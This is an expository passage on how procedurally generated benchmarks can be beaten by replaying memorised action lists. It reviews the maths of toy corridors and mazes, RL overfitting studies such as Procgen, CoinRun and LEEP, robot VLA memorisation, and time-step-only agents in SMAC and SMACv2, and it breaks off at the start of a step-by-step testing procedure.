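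Recording on random seeds is slightly less efficient because some worlds come up more than once. On average, 100 such recordings cover about 95 different worlds. It takes about 710 to cover half the worlds and 2,360 to cover 90% of them.

A patient collector could make this many recordings, but the number needed grows in proportion to the number of worlds. A corridor with 32 fair junctions has 2³² worlds, or about 4.3 billion. There, 100 recordings cover about 2 worlds in 100 million, and covering half would take about 3 billion recordings. The sign reader wins 52% of the time without any recordings.

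The number of different worlds matters, and a large range of seeds doesn't guarantee a large number of worlds. With 32-bit seeds, the ten-junction generator can take 4.3 billion seeds but still builds only 1,024 worlds, each from about four million seeds. The library of 100 recordings then scores 9.8% on seeds that nobody has used before.

### What secrecy adds

All of this assumes that the owner of the library doesn't know which worlds the test will use. Suppose a test uses five seeds of the 32-junction generator, published in advance. The owner builds those five worlds, finds the winning turns and stores five recordings. The program that replays them scores 100%, although the generator has billions of other worlds. The sign reader still averages 52%, so the test ranks a program that memorised five answers above one that can handle any corridor.

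If the five seeds are secret, the owner has to prepare for every world that might come up. The same five recordings then have about a 1 in 170 million chance of including any of the test worlds. The sign reader's score doesn't change, because it never depended on knowing the seeds.

Secrecy and variety therefore only work together. With only 1,024 worlds, a complete library has an answer for every seed, including the secret ones. Even with billions of worlds, a few stored answers are enough if the test seeds are published.

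### When some worlds are more likely than others

So far every correct turn has been a fair coin flip. If the correct turn is instead left 90% of the time at each of the ten junctions, all 1,024 worlds are still possible, but the one in which every correct turn is left comes up 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A player who always turns left wins in that world without looking at anything.

| Player | Fair junctions | 90% left |
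|---|---|---|
| A recording from a random seed | 0.1% | 13.7% |
| The best fixed list | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| The sign reader | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| A player who knows the seed | 100% | 100% |

The recording and the best fixed list now score differently. At each junction, a recorded turn is correct in a new world with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so over ten junctions a recording scores 0.82¹⁰, or about 13.7%, on average. A recording made in the all-left world is identical to the best fixed list and scores 35%. A recording with three right turns scores about 0.05%, because right turns that were correct in the original world are usually wrong in others.

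A library benefits much more. With recordings of the 100 most likely worlds, it covers 95% of new seeds, up from 9.8% when the junctions were fair, and it beats the sign reader. Even 100 recordings from random seeds cover about 80%. When most of the probability falls on a few worlds, the number of possible worlds is a poor guide to how hard they are to memorise. Keeping the test seeds secret doesn't help, because a new seed often produces a world that has already been recorded.

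*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey of methods for acting on incomplete information, calls a policy that always takes the same action a *blind policy*. It uses blind policies to get a quick lower bound on the best policy's score, but warns that the bound is usually far too low. In the corridor, the bound is exactly the score of the best fixed list. Testers can run a blind policy for each available action before they interpret other agents' results. If the junctions are biased, an agent can score 35% while ignoring every sign, even though that score would be impressive with fair junctions.

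The bias also affects how accurately an agent must read signs for observing to be useful. When the sign reader reads a sign in the biased corridor as pointing right, it has either read a rare sign correctly or misread a common one. At 98% accuracy, the reading has about an 84% chance of being correct, so the agent should turn right. At 90% accuracy, the two explanations are equally likely. Below that, the best policy is to ignore the signs and always turn left, so observing has no value even though the worlds still differ.

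### Fixed lists that work in every world

In the ten-junction corridor, one wrong turn ends the episode. If a barrier blocked wrong turns instead, the player would stay at the junction and could try again. A list of 20 moves alternating left and right would then win in all 1,024 worlds, because one of every two consecutive moves would be the correct turn. No shorter list works in every world, since one world needs ten lefts and another needs ten rights.

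In this corridor the best fixed list wins every time, so observing helps only if the score counts moves. The alternating list takes 15 moves on average, while a player who reads the signs perfectly takes 10. Against a human baseline of 10 moves, a 15-move run would earn 44% under the ARC-AGI-3 formula.

Funke, Nusser and Storandt, in *The Simultaneous Maze Solving Problem*, looked for such lists in ordinary grid mazes. Each cell is free or blocked, and the player must get from the upper left corner to the lower right. A move into a blocked cell or the outer wall has no effect. They wanted the shortest list that reaches the goal in every solvable maze of a given size, and suggested that a robot could use one to leave a room after its sensors fail.

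We can compare these lists with a recording of a shortest route, which only goes right and down. In a four-by-four maze, such a route takes six moves through seven cells. The other nine cells can be free or blocked without affecting the route, so the recording works in 2⁹ = 512 mazes. If any cell on the route is blocked, the player loses a move and can't reach the goal in time.

| Maze size | Solvable mazes | Mazes one recording solves | Shortest list found for all mazes |
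|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 51 | 16 (31%) | 11 moves |
| 4 × 4 | 3,828 | 512 (13%) | 29 moves |
| 5 × 5 | 1,225,194 | 65,536 (5.3%) | 551 moves |
| 6 × 6 | 1,636,193,228 | 33,554,432 (2.1%) | 3,728 moves |

One recording works in millions of six-by-six mazes, but these are only 2% of the total. The list of moves that works in every six-by-six maze is hundreds of times longer than a ten-move recording. A shorter list may exist, since Funke and colleagues proved only that at least 31 moves are necessary. For four-by-four mazes, they showed that the shortest such list has between 27 and 29 moves.

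A simple method finds such a list. It solves the first maze, runs the same moves in the second, and then adds whatever moves are needed to reach the goal from where the player ends up. It runs this longer list in the third maze, extends it again, and repeats the process for each remaining maze. The method works because no move can leave the player stuck.

### Why a long enough random list works

Aleliunas, Karp and colleagues (1979) had already proved a more general result in *Random Walks, Universal Traversal Sequences, and the Complexity of Maze Problems*. They considered networks of rooms in which every room has the same number of numbered doors. A *universal traversal sequence* is a fixed list of door numbers that takes a walker through every room of every connected network of a given size, from any starting room and however the doors are numbered. *On Traversal Sequences, Exploration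 Sequences and Completeness of Kolmogorov Random Strings* (Koucký, 2003) reports their theorem that, for n rooms with d doors each, a list no longer than a constant times d²n³ log n is enough. Most random lists of that length work.

Funke and colleagues adapted the argument to mazes. For the four-by-four size it goes as follows:

1. In any solvable maze, a player who moves at random visits every reachable cell within 960 moves on average, at most.
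2. The chance of taking more than twice the average is at most one half. So 1,920 random moves miss the goal no more than half the time, wherever the player starts.
3. A list of 17 such blocks has 32,640 moves. The chance that all 17 blocks miss the goal is at most 1 in 2¹⁷, or 1 in 131,072.
4. There are at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 mazes. On average, a random list therefore fails in at most 65,536 / 131,072 = 0.5 of them.
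5. A list can't fail in half a maze. If the average is below one, at least one list must fail in none.

The argument shows that a list of 32,640 moves exists without producing one, and 29 moves turned out to be enough. *Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space* (2004) had already given an algorithm that uses very little memory to write out similar lists for any network of a given size. Each instruction in these lists counts doors from the one the walker entered through. According to *On expander graphs and connectivity in small space*, such a list "will get one out of every maze, and through the streets of every city", provided the city is no larger than the one the list was made for and has no one-way streets.

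### What these lists require

One-way streets matter because the player can't undo a mistake. Koucký points out that a universal list for one-way networks has to grow exponentially with the number of rooms. Suppose, for example, that a wrong turn in the corridor now sends the player back to the first junction. To win, the player must make ten correct turns in a row, so a universal list has to contain all 1,024 possible runs of ten turns. Even if these runs overlap as much as possible, the list needs at least 1,033 moves, whereas 20 were enough when a wrong turn was only blocked.

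In the original corridor, where a wrong turn ends the episode, no list of turns works in every world, whatever its length. Any two different worlds have different correct turns at some junction, so any list fails in at least one of them.

The worlds must also have a known maximum size, since a list that covers every maze of 16 cells can run out before the player crosses a maze of 100. It isn't clear that an endless list would work for worlds of unlimited size. *Exceptional graphs for the random walk* (2018) leaves open whether any universal sequence exists for the infinite square grid, and proves that the usual method of choosing moves at random fails there.

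Finally, the lists are long. Koucký cites a lower bound on their length that grows as n²·⁵¹ for networks of n rooms with a fixed number of doors per room, three or more, so doubling the number of rooms raises the minimum by a factor of about 5.7. Many games have time limits, enemies or a score that counts moves, and a player who bumps into walls for thousands of moves will do badly even if no single mistake is fatal.

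### Planning without observation

Mazes are one case of *conformant planning*, in which a planner looks for a list of actions that reaches the goal without observing anything along the way. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as a list that works from every possible initial state. If actions can have several outcomes, the plan must also work for all of them.

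*Answer Set Planning* (2022) uses a standard example with a bomb and a toilet. Dunking the bomb in the toilet makes it safe unless the toilet is clogged, and flushing clears any clog. The plan "flush, dunk" works whether or not the toilet was clogged. A recording made when the toilet was clear might contain only "dunk", which would fail with a clogged toilet.

The planner tracks a *belief state*, the set of all states the player could be in. At the start of the example the toilet may be clogged or clear, and after the flush it can only be clear. The plan succeeds because its first action removes the difference between the two possible worlds. Similarly, pushing against a wall in a maze can bring players who started in different cells to the same cell.

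Some differences can't be removed safely. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) requires every action in the plan to be permissible in every state the player could be in. In its example, starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off breaks this rule. If the player has no way to switch the power off, or can do so only after looking, there is no conformant plan.

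Conformant plans are also harder to find and to check than ordinary ones. Replaying a recording once in the world where it was made is enough to check it, but a conformant plan has to work in every possible world, and there are more than nine trillion solvable mazes even at seven by seven. Funke and colleagues avoided building every maze by trying to construct one that the plan fails to solve, but finding plans for the six-by-six mazes still took several days.

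### What a recording leaves out

A recording of one success is known to win only in the world where it was made, and a good player records only the moves that world required. In the corridor where wrong turns are blocked, a player who reads every sign correctly records ten turns. Replaying them wins in only one of the 1,024 worlds. A wrong turn now does no harm beyond using up a move, but even one blocked move leaves too few to finish. The alternating list wins in every world, but it needs ten more moves.

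A clumsier player's recording can win in more worlds. Suppose a player ignores the signs and tries left first at every junction, then right if left is blocked. In a world where the correct turns alternate between left and right, this player needs 15 moves. Five of them are mistakes, but the same moves may be correct in another world. Replayed in all 1,024 worlds, the 15-move recording wins in 274 (27%), including the one where it was made. If every correct turn had been right, the player would have recorded the 20-move alternating list, which wins in every world.

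## Do trained policies memorise worlds too?

A trained policy can receive the current screen as input before every action and still rely on recognising a world from its training, for example by the arrangement of the walls. Sticky actions have little effect on such a policy. Testing on held-out seeds reveals this reliance, though a policy can also fail on them for other reasons.

### A small example

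Suppose, in the earlier example of a corridor with ten junctions, that each of the 1,024 corridors has its own pattern painted on every wall. Three policies train on the same 100 corridors. A pattern matcher learns which turns go with each of the 100 patterns, and guesses when it sees a new one. A hybrid also learns the patterns, but in an unfamiliar corridor it reads the signs with 90% accuracy. A sign reader ignores the patterns and reads every sign with 98% accuracy.

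| Policy | Training corridors | Held-out corridors | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9 points |
| Hybrid | 100% | 34.9% | 65.1 points |
| Sign reader | 81.7% | 81.7% | 0 points |

The sign reader has the lowest training score and by far the highest held-out score. A learning algorithm that optimises only the training score would rank the other two policies equally, and both above the sign reader.

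The gap also depends on how the testers pick the test worlds. If they draw from all 1,024 corridors, about a tenth of the test corridors also appeared in training, so the hybrid scores 41% and its gap shrinks to 59 points. This overlap hardly matters when training uses a few hundred levels and the generator can build billions.

### Mazes that could only be memorised

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on small maze games in which a seed determined each level. The agent saw the whole map, including the walls, the objects and its own position. Two of the objects were worth 1 point each, two were worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 ended the episode, so a perfect score was 2.1. An agent that hadn't found the key after 200 steps lost a point.

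The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on other levels. They then repeated the experiment with random rewards. In each training level, the seed determined whether each object's value changed sign, with a probability of one half, so a red diamond could earn the agent a point in one level and lose it a point in the next. The picture didn't show which objects had changed, so to do well an agent had to recognise the level and remember what its objects were worth.

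These scores are from the simplest mazes, which were empty rooms nine cells wide. Each is an average over the three runs out of 20 with the best training scores.

| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: held-out | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
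| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the agents always got a perfect training score, while their held-out scores ranged from below zero to perfect. With random rewards, there was no general rule to learn, so held-out scores were bound to be poor and the training scores are more informative. The agents memorised the objects' values in 1,000 levels almost perfectly, and even with 10,000 levels they earned more than half the available points.

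Zhang and colleagues then tested whether noise prevents memorisation. They trained agents with random starting positions, with sticky actions at the usual stickiness of 0.25, or with both. Random starts raised the held-out scores a little, but in the simplest mazes the agents still learned the random-reward levels almost perfectly. The two kinds of noise together made large sets of random levels harder to learn in mazes with scattered obstacles, but had little effect in mazes with tunnels.

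They also tested whether noise can reveal memorisation that has already happened. They trained agents without noise, then added it while the agents replayed their training levels. Agents that had failed on held-out levels still scored well. In one version of sticky actions, the environment repeats the action the agent *requested* one step earlier, so at a stickiness of 0.99 almost every request takes effect a step late. An agent trained on only ten levels could still get a nearly perfect score under these conditions. In the version described earlier, the environment repeats the action it last *executed*, and very high stickiness ruined every agent's score, whether the agent had trained on 10 levels or 10,000.

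Individual episodes suggest why noise is a poor detector of memorisation. Zhang and colleagues describe what the ten-level agent had learned as a "soft" lookup table. Sticky actions usually left it in or near a position it had met in training, where it had already learned what to do. When the researchers started it in a distant part of a familiar tunnel maze, it bumped into walls until time ran out. Another agent, trained on 1,000 random-reward levels, coped well with a new starting position because it had learned to navigate, so the random start didn't reveal that it had also memorised the value of each object. The researchers picked these episodes by hand as illustrations, and they recommend held-out levels as the more direct test, even in noisy games.

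### How many levels are enough?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the gap over a wider range of training sets. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game with levels generated from seeds. The character starts at the far left, must reach a coin at the far right, and dies if it touches an obstacle. Only the coin earns a reward, so the score is effectively the percentage of levels completed.

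Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth had an unlimited supply and encountered about two million levels. Each agent played for 256 million steps. The researchers ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time, for both a small neural network from earlier Atari research and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

| Training levels | Small network: training / held-out | Gap | Deeper network: training / held-out | Gap |
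|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% / 66.8% | 32.7 | 99.4% / 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9% / 70.5% | 27.3 | 99.2% / 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7% / 72.5% | 23.2 | 97.7% / 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2% / 78.4% | 11.8 | 97.7% / 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2% / 87.6% | 1.7 | 98.0% / 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9% / 90.0% | 0.8 | 98.1% / 98.3% | −0.2 |

As the small network's training set grew from 100 to 16,000 levels, its training score fell by 10 points and its held-out score rose by 21. The agent with the highest training score therefore had the lowest held-out score. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to reach the same held-out score, so generalisation depends on the network as well as the number of levels.

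The gap can also shrink with more training mazes. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, the deeper network with an added memory had a gap of 24 points after training on 1,000 mazes, 12 points after 16,000, and about 1 point after 64,000.

Noise during training helped in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and either replaced some of their actions with random ones or rewarded them for acting less predictably. Both methods improved held-out scores more than standard remedies such as covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. This is compatible with the maze results, because CoinRun has a general skill that noise can apparently push an agent towards, and the random-reward mazes have none. In both studies, the researchers needed held-out levels to tell whether the noise had worked.

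A small gap doesn't show what the agent has learned, either. CoinRun agents can do well on new seeds by always heading right instead of looking for the coin.

### The Procgen benchmark

One game is a narrow basis for general claims, so OpenAI researchers built Procgen, a suite of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020). It includes CoinRun, a maze, a space shooter and a game about a fish that eats smaller fish. The seed controls the layout, much of the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. In the standard test of generalisation, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps and then play levels drawn from the full range of seeds. The 200-level version described earlier uses easier levels and needs less compute.

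Small training sets led to large gaps in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close them. In some games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on the training levels as well.

To combine the games into one result, the researchers rescale each game's average score R:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the best achievable score. R_min is the score of a policy trained with its observations blanked out, so it measures how well an agent can score without seeing the game. On the hard setting, R_min is 5 out of 10 in CoinRun, 4 out of 10 in the maze game and 0 out of 40 in the fish game. A CoinRun agent that averages 7.5 therefore gets a normalised score of 0.5. The R_min for CoinRun also makes the 67% held-out score from the earlier CoinRun experiment look less impressive, although the comparison is rough because the two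 versions of the game differ.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels instead of a fresh level for each episode. Every episode began on the same first level, completing a level took the agent to the next, and any failure ended the episode. Atari games are similar, since a player reaches the later stages only by getting through the earlier ones. In most of the games tested, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got beyond the 20th. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, the scores collapsed. They concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

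This experiment changed the order of the levels, but the agents had also trained on only about 20 different levels. The CoinRun results suggest that training on so few would cause a large gap between training and test scores even if their order had been random. Testing the agents on the same 20 levels in a new order would separate the two effects. Either way, the rising training scores were a poor guide to progress.

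### Uncertainty in a fully visible world

Agents can see the whole map in some of these games, yet they act as if something were hidden. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. It can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map scores 100% and training favours it. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

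The new map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know for certain how to read it. Several ways of reading maps fit all the training examples, and they disagree about this one. From the robot's point of view, it is as if someone had picked one of them at random and kept the choice secret. A *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP) is the standard model for acting when part of the state is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call their version an *epistemic* POMDP because what is hidden comes from the agent's limited knowledge and not from anything missing on the screen. In symbols, the score to expect from a policy π in the test is:

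E over M ~ P(M | D) of [ J_M(π) ]

D is everything the agent could learn from the training worlds, M is one complete version of the environment that might be the real one, and P(M | D) is the probability of M given D. J_M(π) is the average score of policy π if M is the real environment. A policy that is perfect in the training worlds can do badly in many of the versions that fit D.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game based on small pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and guesses what the item is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. DQN, the method from the Atari experiments, learned to give the same answer whenever it saw the same picture. If its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. After a wrong guess, one modified agent guessed at random and another tried the next most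 likely answer. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worse than the other two on new ones.

Suppose a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt, a 15% chance of being a coat and a 5% chance of being a dress, and an episode allows 20 guesses. An agent that always says "shirt" loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. One that tries the labels from most to least likely loses only 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 points. An agent with no memory can't rule out labels it has already tried. With unlimited guesses, its best option is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the chances (59%, 26% and 15% here), which loses about 1.3 points on average. This caution is unnecessary on a familiar picture, so training for the highest score doesn't encourage it.

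The best policy for the test generally remembers what has happened so far in the episode and adapts. It may even take actions that would be mistakes in every version of the environment if the agent knew which one it was in. Looking through the windows is an example, since a robot that could read the map would have no reason to do it. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere isn't a reliable substitute, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. It should explore a maze it doesn't understand but walk straight through one it does.

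Ghosh and colleagues turned this into a training method called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with the combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP outperformed PPO, a standard method, on new levels in three of four Procgen games and about matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and finished below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how much of an ordinary agent's generalisation gap comes from ignoring its own uncertainty.

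The zookeeper also shows that a generalisation gap doesn't always come from a lookup table. The robot may have learned a real but imperfect map-reading skill and have no second plan for when that skill fails.

### Robots that reach for the old position

The same questions have come up with *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. They learn largely from demonstrations. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and these changes are too small for a person to notice easily.

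Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved them, reworded the instructions, changed the goals and replaced the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, three models from a group that scores over 90% on the ordinary benchmark.

Moving objects or changing the task reduced success the most. OpenVLA and pi0 never succeeded when the target object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and pi0.5 always failed beyond about 0.4. On one group of tasks, pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, while the other two models scored zero. Zhou and colleagues' summary of the overall result as a collapse to 0.0% describes the worst cases. The effects of new colours, wording and surroundings varied with the model and the task.

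Some of the failures looked much like replay. When the researchers moved an object, the arm reached for the place where it had been in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed on empty air in the usual spot. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

The fall in these scores shows a lack of competence outside the original set of worlds. It isn't a generalisation gap in the strict sense, because most of the changes go beyond what LIBERO's own small variations would produce. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes the failures mainly to memorised action sequences, but also lists fragile visual perception as a problem.

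### Poor perception or memorised movements?

If a robot misses an object that has moved, it may be repeating an old movement, or it may have misjudged where the object is. Comparing changes that require new movements with changes that only affect the picture can help show which is happening. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another modified version of LIBERO, includes both kinds of change. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives success rates on the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks for models trained only on ordinary LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is a later variant of OpenVLA. FlowMem, a new method, adapts stored movements to what the camera currently shows.

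| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | FlowMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 88.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 82.2% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 71.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 36.6% |

Changing the camera angle doesn't change where the arm has to go, so a robot replaying a recording without using its camera would still succeed. OpenVLA failed more than 99% of the time after this change, so plain replay can't explain those failures. They support the view that many robot failures come from poor perception, although a model that matches pictures to stored movements would also fail if it could no longer match the picture.

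The newer models cope much better with visual changes, but they still fail about two-thirds of the time when the arm starts in a different position. A new starting position requires a different movement, and FlowMem also improved least on this test. On these figures, better perception has removed many of the failures but has done little to help the robots produce movements they haven't practised.

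Training on varied scenes may not remove the problem either. *ProbeAct* (2026) tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on *LIBERO-Plus* changes, including new starting positions for the robot. With new starting positions, it still succeeded only about 21% to 36% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. A tool that corrected bad grasps as they happened added 2 to 7 percentage points. *ProbeAct* treats the remaining failures as memorisation, but such corrections would also help a robot that misjudges distances.

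Keeping the scene familiar and changing the robot's task separates the two explanations better. *LIBERO-Plus* did this by changing the instruction to name a different target object already in the scene. The models kept performing the original task, and success fell almost to zero. Since the picture was unchanged, poor vision is an unlikely cause, but poor language understanding might be one.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) addresses that possibility by examining the models' internal states as well as their behaviour. When pi0.5 was given a new verb, it carried out the task it had learned for that scene, and when it was given a new object, it carried out a different task from its training. So the words selected which stored movement the model performed. The study found that two kinds of VLA model could respond to language and track objects visually but still choose the wrong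 action. This is the strongest evidence here that memorisation can cause a failure even when perception works.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a trained robot that puts a tin of soup in a basket on command, but drops it on the floor when the basket is moved five centimetres to the left. The researchers also recorded the internal activity of a model, pi0.5, during one task and inserted it while the camera showed the scene for another. The model reproduced the first task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real robot arm, the same technique switched the task in 26 of 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another, while inserting activity in a random direction never did. The inserted activity can therefore produce a complete movement that overrides what the camera shows. This doesn't show why the robot fails when the basket is moved,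 because the technique might work even on a model that normally uses its camera well.

Time can also act as a cue. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tested a robot policy with a memory on tasks such as picking something up a set number of times and then pressing a button. The researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds without moving any objects. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on the picking task and from 44 to 10 on a swinging task. The policy usually pressed the button too early, as if the time spent waiting had counted towards the task. In tasks with two or more repetitions, no episode with pauses succeeded. When the researchers hid the pauses from the policy's memory and stopped its clock, nearly all of those episodes succeeded.

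The policy observes the scene and can handle the objects, but it tracks its progress partly by elapsed time, much as an open-loop policy does. Poor perception can't explain its failures after a pause, since the objects looked the same before and after. The way the policy stores past video contributes to the problem. When the researchers limited its stored video to the amount it would have kept during a pause, it failed in the same way without any pause.

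*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* traces the memorised movements to the training examples. If an instruction nearly always goes with the same movement, a model can learn to choose the movement from the words alone. The paper proposes adding examples in which the same instruction calls for different actions, depending on what the robot can see in the scene.

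## What must a generator vary for memorised play to fail?

A generator has to vary whatever determines which actions are correct. New colours or scenery can confuse a trained policy, but they don't affect a recording, which works in any world where the same moves win. The worlds also have to be numerous, solvable and similar in difficulty, because otherwise a low score may reflect a flaw in the test.

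### More worlds are not always harder to memorise

The toy generator builds 125 worlds by choosing a row each for the doorway, the coin and the enemy. The player picks up the coin by passing over it. The table shows how often a shortest route to the coin, recorded in one random world, succeeds when replayed in another if the seed changes only some of these features and the rest stay as they are under seed 42.

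| What the seed changes | Possible worlds | Chance that a recording wins in a new world |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 5 | 100% |
| Coin | 5 | 48% |
| Doorway | 5 | 20% |
| Doorway and coin | 25 | 10.4% |
| Doorway, coin and enemy | 125 | 10.4% |

Moving the doorway reduces replay's success the most, because an agent replaying a recording made for a doorway in another row runs into the wall. Moving the coin reduces it less, because a route to a distant coin also collects any coin on the way. Randomising the enemy's row multiplies the number of worlds by five but does not make replay less successful, because the enemy is never on the route.

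A designer can run this check on a real generator by recording a win in each of several worlds and replaying it in the others. A low success rate isn't enough to show that memorised play fails, because some other fixed list of actions may do much better than any recording. Researchers trained agents to find such lists in a set of StarCraft battles.

### Fixed battles in StarCraft

Ellis and colleagues used the fixed battles of the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) to compare ordinary agents with agents that received only the time step and a number identifying their unit. The table lists some of the battles used for the results described earlier. Most battles are named after their units: m for marines, s for stalkers, z for zealots, c for colossi, h for hydralisks and zg for zerglings.

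| Result for time-step-only agents | Battles |
|---|---|
| Matched ordinary agents (MAPPO) | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Did much worse but still won often (MAPPO) | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Learned nothing with MAPPO, did well with QMIX | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Found no good policy with either algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

The paper plots the win rates for individual battles but doesn't list them. In "corridor", one of the four failures, six zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

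The time-step-only agents had some information besides the time step. SMAC gives each unit a list of the actions currently available, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place, so an agent could in effect learn "attack enemy 3 at step 20 if it is close enough". A pure recording has no such condition, so these results may overstate what replay could achieve.

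QMIX learns to estimate the reward the team can still expect, called the Q-value. In a second experiment, the researchers trained another network to reproduce these estimates with some or all of the information about the battle hidden. Hiding everything except the time step raised the error by at most 7% of the average Q-value in any SMAC battle they tested. The battles evidently unfolded in much the same way each time, so the time step was a good guide to how they were going.

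### What SMACv2 randomises

SMACv2, which replaces SMAC, draws new teams and starting positions for every episode. Each team belongs to one of StarCraft's three races, and its units are drawn from three types with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. In one layout, the agents' units start at random places on one side of the map, and the enemies mirror them on the other. In the second layout, the agents' units start in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also gives units sight and attack ranges close to those of the real game, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for every unit type.

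If the program draws each unit independently, the chance that two five-unit teams of the same race have the same type in every position is:

(0.45² + 0.45² + 0.1²)⁵ ≈ 1.2%

For ten units it is about 0.015%. Replaying a recording made with one team will therefore usually give orders to the wrong kinds of unit, even if the starting positions are the same.

Ellis and colleagues then repeated their tests. The time-step-only agents didn't learn a good policy in any of the 15 types of battle (five for each race), even when they were given the list of possible actions. Ordinary agents had roughly even win rates when the two sides were equal in number, and very low ones when they were outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. In the Q-value experiment on five-unit battles, hiding everything but the time step now raised the error by 12% to 18% of the average, depending on the race.

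The researchers also removed the changes one at a time to see which made the battles harder. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of the time. Battles with a single unit type were easier too, while the new sight and attack ranges made little difference. These tests used ordinary agents, so they don't show whether random starting positions alone would defeat the time-step-only agents.

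*HyPOLE* (2026) used another modified version, MessySMAC, which adds noise to the observations and begins each episode with random steps. The noise makes the game harder for agents that use the observations, but only the random steps can disrupt a replayed recording, because replay ignores observations.

### Hidden information that nobody needs

Limiting what agents can see doesn't necessarily make observation more important either. *GlobeDiff* (2026) cut the units' sight range from 9 to 3 and found that MAPPO's win rate fell by only about 3 percentage points. Its text places this test in SMACv2, but its chart caption refers to the original SMAC. *GlobeDiff* had to remove enemy types and health from each unit's observations to make the hidden information matter.

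Ellis and colleagues had expected some of this. They wanted units to depend on information that only a teammate had, and didn't think random teams and positions achieved this. So they added an optional challenge in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it, while every other unit can see that enemy with probability p. The trained teams came close to solving some of the battles with p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0.

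Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, question whether the standard SMACv2 redesign increased this dependence. They measured whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions, using maps from both versions in a related environment called SMAX. It helped in six of the nine older maps and two of the three newer ones, or 67% of each. With only three newer maps, one different result would have changed their figure by 33 points. The finding concerns cooperation, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that SMACv2 defeats fixed lists of actions.

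SMACv2 remains in use. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), for example, tested a new method on both versions.

### The time-step-only test, step by step

Any designer who can train agents on a benchmark can run the same kind of test:

1. Train an ordinary agent with a standard algorithm, to confirm that it can learn the task.
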